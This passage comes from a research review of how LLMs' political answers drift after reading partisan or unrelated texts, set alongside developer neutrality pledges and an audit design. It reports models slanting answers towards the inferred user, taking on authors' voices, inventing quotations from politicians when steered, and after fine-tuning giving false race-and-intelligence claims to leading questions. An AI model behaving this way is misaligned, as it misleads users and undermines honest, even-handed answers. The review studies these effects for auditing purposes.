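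| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative texts | Grok 4, progressive texts | DeepSeek V3.1, conservative texts | DeepSeek V3.1, progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Text without the closest 10 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Text without the closest 50 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Text without the closest 100 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
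| Text without the closest 200 | 90.0% | 53.4% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Only the closest 10 | 76.7% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Only the closest 50 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Only the closest 100 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Only the closest 200 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Grok 4 changed as many answers after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences removed as it did after reading the full texts. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from a text's broad framing rather than from what it says about the topic, though they say the mechanism remains unclear.

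The last four rows weaken that conclusion. According to the paper, the relevant sentences alone did not produce the same degree of change, but for Grok 4, 50 of them did. Either part of the book was enough on its own, so the test can't show which part causes the change when the model reads both. DeepSeek's results add little because each figure covers about 30 answers, from three texts and ten topics, and the shifts after the full texts amount to only five and three answers.

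An 80,000-word book has perhaps 3,000 or 4,000 sentences, so about 95% of it remains after the largest cut. A general defence of free markets is an argument against a minimum wage even if it never mentions wages, and an embedder could easily miss it. The test therefore makes it unlikely that Grok 4 was just looking up the author's position on each topic, but the model may still have been applying the author's principles. Grok 4's 90% is far above the 34% it averaged after conservative texts in the main experiment, which suggests that these ten topics were unusually easy to shift.

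### Text with no argument in it

A text that makes no political argument is a better test, because if a model's answers shift after reading it, new information can't be the reason. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) placed the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement in the Political Compass Test. Six articles were about everyday objects, six about kinds of music and six about recent American presidents.

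*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) notes that even minimal paraphrases can change a model's answers to the test. D'Avenia and Basile therefore asked for each opinion in 40 different ways and let the model answer in its own words. A second model converted the answers into scores from −10 to +10, with higher scores meaning further right on the economic scale and more authoritarian on the social scale.

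| Paragraph about | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.01 |
| George W. Bush | +2.39 | +1.89 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −0.57 |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Classical music | +1.01 | +0.79 |
| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| A table | +1.19 | +0.33 |
| A chair | +0.55 | +0.27 |

The shifts for Clinton, jazz and the chair are too small to distinguish from zero, as are the economic shift for gospel and the social shift for the table.

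An encyclopedia's introduction to Donald Trump moved the model more than five points to the right on economics, even though it doesn't argue for his policies. For comparison, the test's own website put Trump and Hillary Clinton only about one point apart on that scale in 2016. After the Trump paragraph, the model sometimes answered as Trump, with phrases such as "Folks, let me tell you". After the one on heavy metal, it sometimes wrote as a fan, and one answer began "As a sink". Continuing a voice explains these answers better than only guessing at the user's politics, which would give the model little reason to imitate how Trump speaks.

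All six objects moved the economic score to the right, by an average of 0.9 points. Objects have no political position, so perhaps any added paragraph disturbs the model's usual answers, as the articles on pasta and chess did in Wali and Tayyab's experiment. If so, the objects are a fairer baseline than an empty context. Trump's effect falls to about 4.3 points and Obama's grows to about −2.5 when measured against that baseline.

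These results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, that someone had altered to stop it refusing. The ordinary version took no clear position in about 35% of its answers. Everyday objects barely shifted the answers of Mistral 7B, another small model, so the effect of tables and bottles may be specific to Llama. But the presidents had the largest effect in every model D'Avenia and Basile tested.

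### A partisan direction inside one model

If a few words about a president can shift a model's answers on dozens of subjects, the model may have something like a general partisan setting. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for one in the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and searched each layer for a weighted sum of those numbers that would separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

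At layer 18, the best sum had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time, although many of the tweets had no political content.

The weights in that sum define a direction, and Tam pushed the model's numbers along it while the model completed 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues. The model continued "Medicare for All would" by praising a fairer way to provide health care when pushed to the left, and by predicting "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. It also invented quotations from real politicians and credited text to real columnists. Those inventions look more like the continuation of a partisan news article than a change of opinion.

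Control along this direction was imperfect. Pushing the model to the right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare. Removing the partisan component gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but Medicare for All was still described as "a step back for patient care", a conservative framing. Some partisan information must therefore lie outside this one direction.

A general setting of this kind would explain how a book can affect answers on topics it hardly mentions. But Tam changed the numbers directly and gave the model only short prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that reading a book has the same effect. A direct test would measure the model's position along the direction before and after it reads Kirk, then cancel the difference and see whether the drift disappears.

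Training can also weaken the link between such a setting and the answer. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), by the same researcher, compares Llama before and after the training that makes it an assistant. This time she pushed on narrower features, such as one associated with attacks on Joe Biden. The version without assistant training called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant version still described them neutrally. These pushes moved the model only about an eighth as far along the partisan direction as a push of the same nominal strength on the whole direction, which may help explain why the assistant version stayed neutral.

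Tam argues that training disconnects partisan structure from the output without removing it, and that a long conversation with a partisan user could reconnect it. The first claim has good support in this one small model. The second is a prediction that neither paper tests.

### Drift in the assistant's character

Research on how an assistant's character changes over a conversation is the closest test of that prediction, though little of it concerns politics. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction that separates the ordinary assistant from the other characters. They then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or editing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations, in discussions of AI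 consciousness, and when asked to write in a particular author's voice. The last of these findings suggests that reading a long passage by Kirk might have the same effect.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than how assistant-like the model was before, although that message also reflects the conversation so far. In political role-play, a persona assigned in the first turn also fades as the dialogue grows, according to *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

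Changing the subject may not end the drift, however. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 57 real sessions between people and coding assistants, copied the context at several points, and asked an unrelated question in each copy. A model that might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language might answer "Python" after a long session. When they tested one session on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 3, than after meaningless filler of the same length.

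The change was already present at the first measurement and didn't build up steadily. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. Almost any substantial work seems able to make an assistant less likely to say it has no preferences. This may be related to how Claude Opus 4 stopped refusing political questions once it had arguments to read.

Recency can't be the whole explanation for political drift either. In the summarising experiments described earlier, several models gave more weight to the first text than to later ones. In Geng and colleagues' test of reading length, the share of changed answers levelled off overall, but with two conservative books it generally kept rising up to 80,000 tokens, which would be odd if only the last few pages counted. With two progressive books, any change came early, perhaps because the models had few conservative answers left to change.

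The evidence is strongest against the idea that models move only because they learn new facts. Imitating the author's voice explains the most results, but those results come largely from small models. Guessing the user's politics clearly matters when users state their views, as in Timoneda's abortion conversations, but no experiment here separates it from imitation when the model reads a document. An experiment could do this by telling the model that the user disagrees with the document. The shift should shrink or reverse if the model is adapting to the user, and remain if it is imitating the author.

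### Drift in the context and drift in the weights

All these explanations apply to a model whose weights stay the same. Drift of this kind must end when the software clears the context, because only the context has changed. If an assistant still gives the new answer in a fresh conversation with memory switched off, the cause must be something else, such as a new system prompt or a new version of the model.

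Software often clears less of a conversation than users might expect. Memory can carry notes into the next one. In long sessions, many coding tools replace the older part of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues found that compaction did not reliably restore the assistant's usual character, but a single short exchange reminding the model of its role restored it in nearly all the models they measured. Control exchanges suggested that the interruption may have mattered more than the reminder's wording.

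Models seem to hold a claim more firmly when they are trained on it than when they read it in a prompt. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave models false facts in both ways and then challenged them. The models that had only read the false fact in a prompt largely abandoned it. The trained models kept to it, and one still answered that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If politics works the same way, a good reply from the other side should undo the effect of reading a pamphlet more easily than the effect of retraining. But the finding may not carry over from baking temperatures to political opinions.

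### Training on slanted text

The most direct comparison for politics comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, continuing its training on a small set of examples. One set contained 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and another had left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers named no parties or politicians, and all the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

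Both models also moved on subjects outside economics, including criminal justice and the environment. On these subjects, they shifted by an average of 0.186 to the right and 0.168 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1. 100 conversations about music had a similar effect when the answers favoured country music or, in another set, pop and hip-hop. Information about politics can't explain the effect of the music conversations, and the model seems to have learned what kind of person gives such answers, much as Llama did when it read about gospel music.

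Graham and colleagues also put five of the economics examples into the original model's prompt without training it. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions. The right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects, and fine-tuning moved the model further than prompting did in both political directions. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models were trained on up to 200 examples, four times each. A whole book in the context might affect answers on other subjects more than five short answers do.

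The fine-tuned models sometimes gave extreme answers to leading questions, including false claims about race and intelligence. Those answers are a poor measure of ideology. On a 0-to-1 scale of extremity, the right-leaning economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left ones. It had apparently become more willing to follow a leading question in either direction. The shifts were much smaller on a standard set of opinion survey questions.

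These experiments are most relevant to companies that fine-tune a model for their own use. Fifty workplace advice answers, written in the style of a consultant's copy, moved GPT-4.1 left 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. A company that trained an assistant on such material for its personnel department could unintentionally change the assistant's answers about policing.

These results apply less to the millions of people who talk politics with ChatGPT. If OpenAI later trains on some of those conversations, they will be a small part of a far larger body of text. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one kept a significant shift in only 2 of 10 subject areas. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, also shifted much less than GPT-4.1. A developer would mix in far more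 other data, which would probably weaken the effect of any one user's chats further, although the studies of state media show that a source can still influence a model if it publishes enough.

Even balanced material can shift a model's politics. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers written to favour neither side, and the model moved to the right.

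## What neutrality a developer can promise

Even balanced training material can shift a model's politics, so no developer can honestly guarantee that an assistant's politics will never change. The published commitments are narrower and describe how an assistant should handle a political question. The tests behind them mostly use short prompts, and none is designed to check what the assistant does after reading a partisan document.

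### OpenAI's Model Spec and bias test

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Objectivity is still the default. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully comply. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version that already instructed models to avoid steering users with an agenda. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

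According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Read with the rule against guessing viewpoints, this means that a note that a user runs a small business may change which parts of a tax bill ChatGPT explains to her, but a note that she votes Republican should not change how good the bill sounds. The Princeton audit, which began two days after OpenAI published the new Spec, found that memory still tilted answers slightly towards the user's party.

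OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's test. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins by declaring that the country "is being invaded". Another model grades each reply for five faults:

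- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The grading is strict enough that even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero.

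OpenAI's stated standard is that a model's objectivity should not vary with the slant of the prompt, but in its test it did. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. This is a kind of drift, since the slant comes from the user. But the slanted text was only a sentence or two within the question, so the test is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an 80,000-word book. OpenAI also left web search out of the test because search involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources.

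OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies show signs of political bias. Real traffic includes pasted articles and long arguments, so the sample may well contain some drift, but OpenAI does not report those conversations separately. The total also includes replies about recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

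### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's stated ideal is even-handedness. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to put each side's case in a form that side would recognise. During training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit a set of written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Companies that build on the API do not have to follow these standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own views.

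To test for even-handedness, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of thing from opposite sides, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and well supported. It also records how often the tested model acknowledges the other side and how often it refuses.

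In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic also tested competitors' models, and Geng and colleagues used three of those in their reading experiment.

| Model | Even-handedness score | Stated positions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 10% |

Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in one test and the most easily moved in the other, so a high score for even-handedness does not guarantee that a model will not drift. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic ran Grok with its system prompt but the other two without one.

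The two results are compatible because a paired test compares how a model treats two users with their own slants. A model that argued enthusiastically for whatever each user wanted could score very well. Anthropic notes that its test covers only single replies to short prompts, mostly about American politics.

Grok's score is also striking given what its owner wants. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers professor Moa Johansson says Elon Musk has stated that he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views. A model can apparently lean towards its owner's politics and still give left-wing and right-wing users equally good essays.

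Graders don't always agree on what counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one source of disagreement was that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

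### What the US government requires

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

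Most drift would not break this rule, because the developer does not intend it. If a civil servant uploads a think tank's pamphlet and the assistant's answers shift toward its views, she has arguably prompted the slant herself. Search results are a harder case, since she asked the question but did not choose the pages.

The order also shows how hard it is to define neutrality neutrally. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. Vought (2025), as head of the Office of Management and Budget, left out the example when he restated the principle in guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance requires every vendor to supply basic documents and a way for users to report biased output. For some uses, agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests,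 such as prompt pairs on political topics, and for features that make a model cite its sources. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

A more detailed contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a system's "default behavior" not systematically favour any party, ideology or viewpoint. Vendors must test for bias, correct it at their own expense, give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, and check every year that the system still complies. The clause also mentions monitoring for "drift" but does not define the term. Because it appears next to "degradation in accuracy", it probably refers to gradual changes in performance after deployment. Neither the guidance nor the clause requires a test with partisan material in the context.

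Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Others object to the requirement itself. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations urged the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to remove the "ill-defined" principles from its draft contract terms (EPIC, 2026).

That draft had recently become stricter. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the March 2026 version required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June version requires them to ensure it. Under the June version, compliance depends on what the model writes, however hard the contractor tries, and nobody can guarantee every output of a system that picks its words partly at random.

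### Five meanings of neutrality

These documents use "neutral", "objective" and "even-handed" almost interchangeably, but an assistant can satisfy one meaning of neutrality and fail another.

| Meaning | An assistant satisfies it by | But it may still |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | declining to take a side | slant the facts it gives |
| Presenting all sides | setting out every reasonable view | leave out views it treats as unreasonable |
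| Sitting at the centre | taking positions between the parties | change its answers whenever the parties move |
| Treating mirrored requests alike | helping left and right equally well | tell each side what it wants to hear |
| Not moving | giving the same answer whatever it has read | keep a lopsided baseline |

OpenAI's test penalises unjustified refusals and one-sided coverage, and Anthropic's main score measures how a model treats mirrored requests. Only the last row rules out drift, and no developer or government document here makes a general promise that an assistant won't drift.

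Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, come close to that meaning with what they call uniform neutrality:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

A model should give roughly the same answer to a question when two different users ask it, even if it knows facts about them, such as where they live. The same standard describes an assistant that does not drift, because its answer after reading a pamphlet is roughly the same as its answer with no context.

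They also describe the reverse, reflective neutrality, in which the system mirrors each user's own bias. They compare this to a therapist who repeats a patient's thoughts back without judging them. Timoneda's "engager", which gives users different answers depending on their views, would count as neutral in this sense. A developer who promises only "neutrality" could therefore be promising either this or its opposite.

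Presenting all sides is difficult for a different reason, because someone must first decide which questions have more than one reasonable side. Fisher and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer directly when they asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Someone who regards freedom from slavery as settled would not consider an answer that presents several views on it neutral.

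### The political centre depends on the country

The centre of one country's politics can be partisan in another, which complicates what may be the most intuitive meaning of neutrality, sitting at the centre. For example, an assistant that supports publicly funded health care for everyone would look moderate in Sweden, where that is an ordinary position, but left-wing in parts of the United States, where it is disputed.

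Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tried to locate the political centre in Sweden before the parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 propositions, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish, and another model rated each text on a five-step scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

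The researchers could compare the models with the parties on 97 of the propositions, where the voting guides had coded the parties' positions as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest, were closest to all six models, although Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to the university's press release, the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics.

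Bruinsma and colleagues contrast this with a similar American study in which every model leaned towards the Democrats, and suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics explains part of the difference. That is plausible, though the two studies also differed in the issues and languages they used. In the Swiss questionnaire described earlier, the models' answers placed them to the left of parliament's centre.

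The Swedish result is weaker evidence of centrism than it looks. The parties' codes are never zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party whose views the guides recorded as mildest. ChatGPT's model came nearest to this, with mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions, and its distances from the eight parties ranged only from 1.52 to 1.78.

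The models also tended to support whatever proposition they were given. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 propositions when the wording was neutral. This may be partly because "neutral" prompts could still ask, for example, for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although those proposals point in opposite political directions. A model that agrees with proposals from both sides will score somewhere in the middle even if it holds no centrist views.

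Grok is harder to explain this way because it opposed the third gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92). It was also much more willing than the others to require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants. All these results depend on an automated classifier that the researchers have not finished checking against human judgments.

The political centre can also move. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden's Social Democrats have shifted to the right on crime and defence. An assistant that promised to stay at the centre of Swedish politics would have had to follow them, even if no one had learned anything new about crime. So a developer cannot promise both that an assistant will stay at the centre and that its positions will never change.

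### Responsiveness and stability

Users give an assistant documents because they want it to use them. A nurse who uploads a new study on staffing levels and asks whether a minimum staffing law would save lives expects an answer that takes the study into account. In the notation used to define drift, complete stability means that

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x, ∅)

for every context *c*. An assistant that met this condition would give her the same answer it would have given without the study. One that responds to the study must break the condition for at least some documents. No amount of training can remove this conflict, because the two promises contradict each other.

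A developer can reduce the conflict by limiting which answers have to stay the same. The nurse might be asking what the study found, what the evidence as a whole suggests, or whether the law is a good idea. The assistant's account of what the study found should depend almost entirely on the document. Its view of the overall evidence should change as much as one more study warrants. It is reasonable to demand stability mainly in what it says about whether the law is a good idea, and an assistant that takes no side on the law has no stated position that could change.

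This works less well for slant. If the study is the only evidence in the context, the assistant will probably describe it in more detail than the research it remembers from training, so the answer may favour the law without endorsing it. The assistant also has to judge which of the three questions the nurse means, and "What do you make of this law?" could be any of them.

### Is it a fault to be moved by an argument?

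People usually admire someone who changes her mind for a good reason, and a deliberative poll would be pointless if a change of opinion were a defect. A developer's promise that a model's political views will never change would also protect the model's initial lean from correction, even though that lean owes more to training than to any careful weighing of arguments.

The opposing argument is that a user, a search ranking or a propagandist determines what an assistant reads, and the selection may not be fair. There is a competent pamphlet for almost every position, so an assistant that agrees with the last good one it read takes its position from whoever reached it last. If the pamphlet came from a web search, the user may not know that it influenced the assistant.

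A rule from probability theory helps to separate these cases. Suppose a careful reader is 80% confident that a higher minimum wage helps low-paid workers, and she is about to read a think tank's case against it. If she can already predict that the essay will bring her down to 55%, she should be at 55% now, because she already knows that such a case exists. An unexpectedly strong essay should lower her confidence and an unexpectedly weak one should raise it. Averaged over all the essays *c* that she thinks she might be given,

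average of p(y | x, c) = p(y | x, ∅)

The rule allows any single text to move her a long way. What it forbids is predictable movement towards whoever wrote the text.

The models in Geng and colleagues' reading experiment moved in that predictable way. Many of the books, such as Burke's and Marx's, are freely available and were almost certainly in the models' training data, so reading them again should have changed little. A Wikipedia paragraph about Donald Trump and paraphrases of a single document also moved models, although neither added a new argument. Much of the measured drift therefore seems to be a fault, even though changing one's mind is not a fault in itself.

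The rule helps less with news. If an article about last week's budget contains facts that are new to a model, an outside observer may be able to predict which way the article will shift the model's views, and the shift can still be reasonable. Strictly speaking, the rule also applies only to degrees of belief, but a model's political answers may reflect values or habits of wording.

### Impossible, but possible to approximate

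Fisher and colleagues argue that an AI system can't be fully neutral. Moderation is a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. People with opinions produce the training data and rate the model's answers, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer in a particular conversation.

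These arguments show that no assistant can be neutral in every sense at once, but they are less convincing against a promise to be neutral in one stated sense. A developer can train an assistant to refuse nearly every request to say whom to vote for, even if some people think that refusal helps the incumbent. Fisher and colleagues accept that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind them, and they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

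They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Besides refusal, presenting reasonable views, and uniform and reflective neutrality, they suggest giving related facts without answering the question, labelling a biased answer, publishing a system's known biases, and offering many systems with different biases for people to choose from. They rate each method for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest and fails only on user control, because it gives everyone the same answer whether or not they want that.

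The eight methods are more accurately treated as separate promises, each with its own drawbacks, than as approximations of neutrality. "Approximation" suggests a single target that every method gets closer to, but uniform and reflective neutrality lead in opposite directions. If the methods are treated as separate promises, a developer has to say which one it is making, and users can check whether it has kept it.

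### Commitments a developer could keep

The easiest promises for a developer to make are about things it controls directly. It knows when it has changed a model's weights or system prompt, so it can announce the change. The Department of Energy's clause already requires vendors to give advance notice of some changes. With notice, outsiders know when to repeat their tests, though the model can still drift. Developers can't give this kind of notice for the web, where the pages available to a search tool change every hour.

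A developer can also promise that an assistant will return to its baseline in a new session. This holds when memory and custom instructions are off, because the new context contains nothing from earlier sessions. Memory is meant to carry information between sessions, so turning it on conflicts with the promise. A reasonable compromise is to leave political views out of memory unless the user asks to include them, much as Anthropic's default settings leave out beliefs.

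An assistant can usually attribute claims to their sources. If it writes "According to the pamphlet, the policy eliminated 40,000 jobs," the reader knows where the number came from. Without the attribution, the assistant is making the claim itself. But attribution does not show what the assistant left out or who is behind the source.

An assistant can easily put its summary of a document and its own view under separate headings. It is harder to ensure that the document has not influenced the view. An assistant that gives no view avoids this problem, but the MillStone test showed that it may start giving one once the context contains arguments. A developer should therefore make this promise only after testing it with documents in the context.

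A developer can realistically promise to limit slant towards the user only as a measured average. It could commit, for example, to keeping the difference that memory makes below 0.1 standard deviations on a published set of questions. It would also need to limit how often individual answers shift sharply, since the average can be small even when a few answers tilt heavily. A promise about facts alone would not be enough, because slant is largely a matter of how an answer communicates them. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* assures users that its personalisation settings "don't change the facts" but tailor how ChatGPT communicates them.

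Equal responsiveness to both sides is the hardest of these commitments to define. Suppose an assistant supports a policy in 80% of its answers. A text in favour can raise that by at most 20 percentage points, while a text against can lower it by up to 80, so equal movement in percentage points is a poor standard. It is fairer to compare changes in odds. The assistant starts at odds of 4 to 1, and it responds equally to both texts if the supporting one doubles the odds to 8 to 1 (89% support) and the opposing one halves them to 2 to 1 (67%).

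Even then, somebody has to find two texts of equal strength. On a factual question, one side may have better evidence, and an assistant that moved equally far toward each side would be wrong. The commitment therefore makes most sense for disputes about values, with pairs of texts that people on each side have accepted as fair statements of their own case.

A developer could keep several of these promises by making the assistant say less. The models trained to avoid biased news did this, dropping about half of the non-partisan facts. Any limit on slant or movement therefore needs to be paired with a minimum amount of useful information in the answers.

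## How to audit a deployed assistant for drift

To audit an assistant for drift, an auditor puts different texts in its context, asks the same political questions after each one, and compares the answers. No study described so far applies all the necessary controls to a deployed product, but researchers have tried most parts of such an audit separately.

### Questions and tasks

The best audit questions test the developer's own promises. If the developer says its assistant takes no side, the audit needs direct questions about contested issues, such as whether abortion should be legal. If it says the assistant's answers aren't slanted, the audit needs open questions, such as what a $15 minimum wage would do. A few tasks with software tools, such as ranking grant applications or choosing articles for a newsletter, show whether a change in the assistant's answers also affects its actions.

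Agreeing should be the left-wing answer on half of the agree-or-disagree statements and the right-wing answer on the other half. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and found that agreement is right-wing on 36 and left-wing on 20. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look more conservative on that test than it is.

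An assistant's answers to direct political questions are also unstable. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, made answers more stable by putting people's survey responses in the prompt as examples. This helps when comparing models, but in a drift audit the examples would themselves be political reading, and their effect would mix with that of the text being tested. Asking each question in several wordings is safer.

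Each question needs its own copy of the conversation, because an answer becomes part of the context for the next question. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 in a single prompt. Two scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than two scores from the same day did, probably because he reshuffled the list every day.

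The auditor should report refusals separately, because an average that treats them as neutral answers can hide a change in behaviour, as in Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases. What an assistant reads can also make it answer questions it would otherwise refuse, so the answers before and after reading may cover different questions. To check how much this matters, the auditor can calculate the shift twice, counting every refusal first as a left-wing answer and then as a right-wing one.

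### Five arms

The test has five versions, called arms. All five use the same questions, settings and instruction, such as "Summarise this text", except that the first arm has no text to summarise.

| Arm | What the assistant reads | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Nothing beyond the product's own instructions | Baseline position |
| Unrelated | A text of equal length on a nonpolitical subject | Effect of reading anything at all |
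| Left | A left-wing case | Drift after one-sided reading |
| Right | A right-wing case | Drift after one-sided reading |
| Balanced | Both cases, each at half length | Drift after balanced reading |

Half of the balanced conversations should put the left-wing case first, since the order of two texts can affect the answer. The left and right texts should match in subject, length and type of writing. The audit needs several pairs, because a result from only one pair might reflect how well one of the texts was written.

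The unrelated arm also needs several texts, because even an article about pasta can move a model's answers. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a study of how training changes whom a model believes when it checks facts, reports that training changed a model's reaction to a speaker's favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as much as its reaction to the speaker's job. If the researchers had tested only jobs, they might have taken the change for a prejudice about jobs. In a drift audit, the spread among the unrelated texts shows how large a shift has to be before politics is a likely explanation.

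All the arms should run at the same time. If the left arm runs on Monday and the right arm on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like drift. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reaching the same models. The software used in the study held each question until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds.

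### Calculating the drift

Let R be the share of answers on the right in each arm. The net shift after each one-sided text is

N(right text) = R(right text) − R(unrelated)

N(left text) = R(left text) − R(unrelated)

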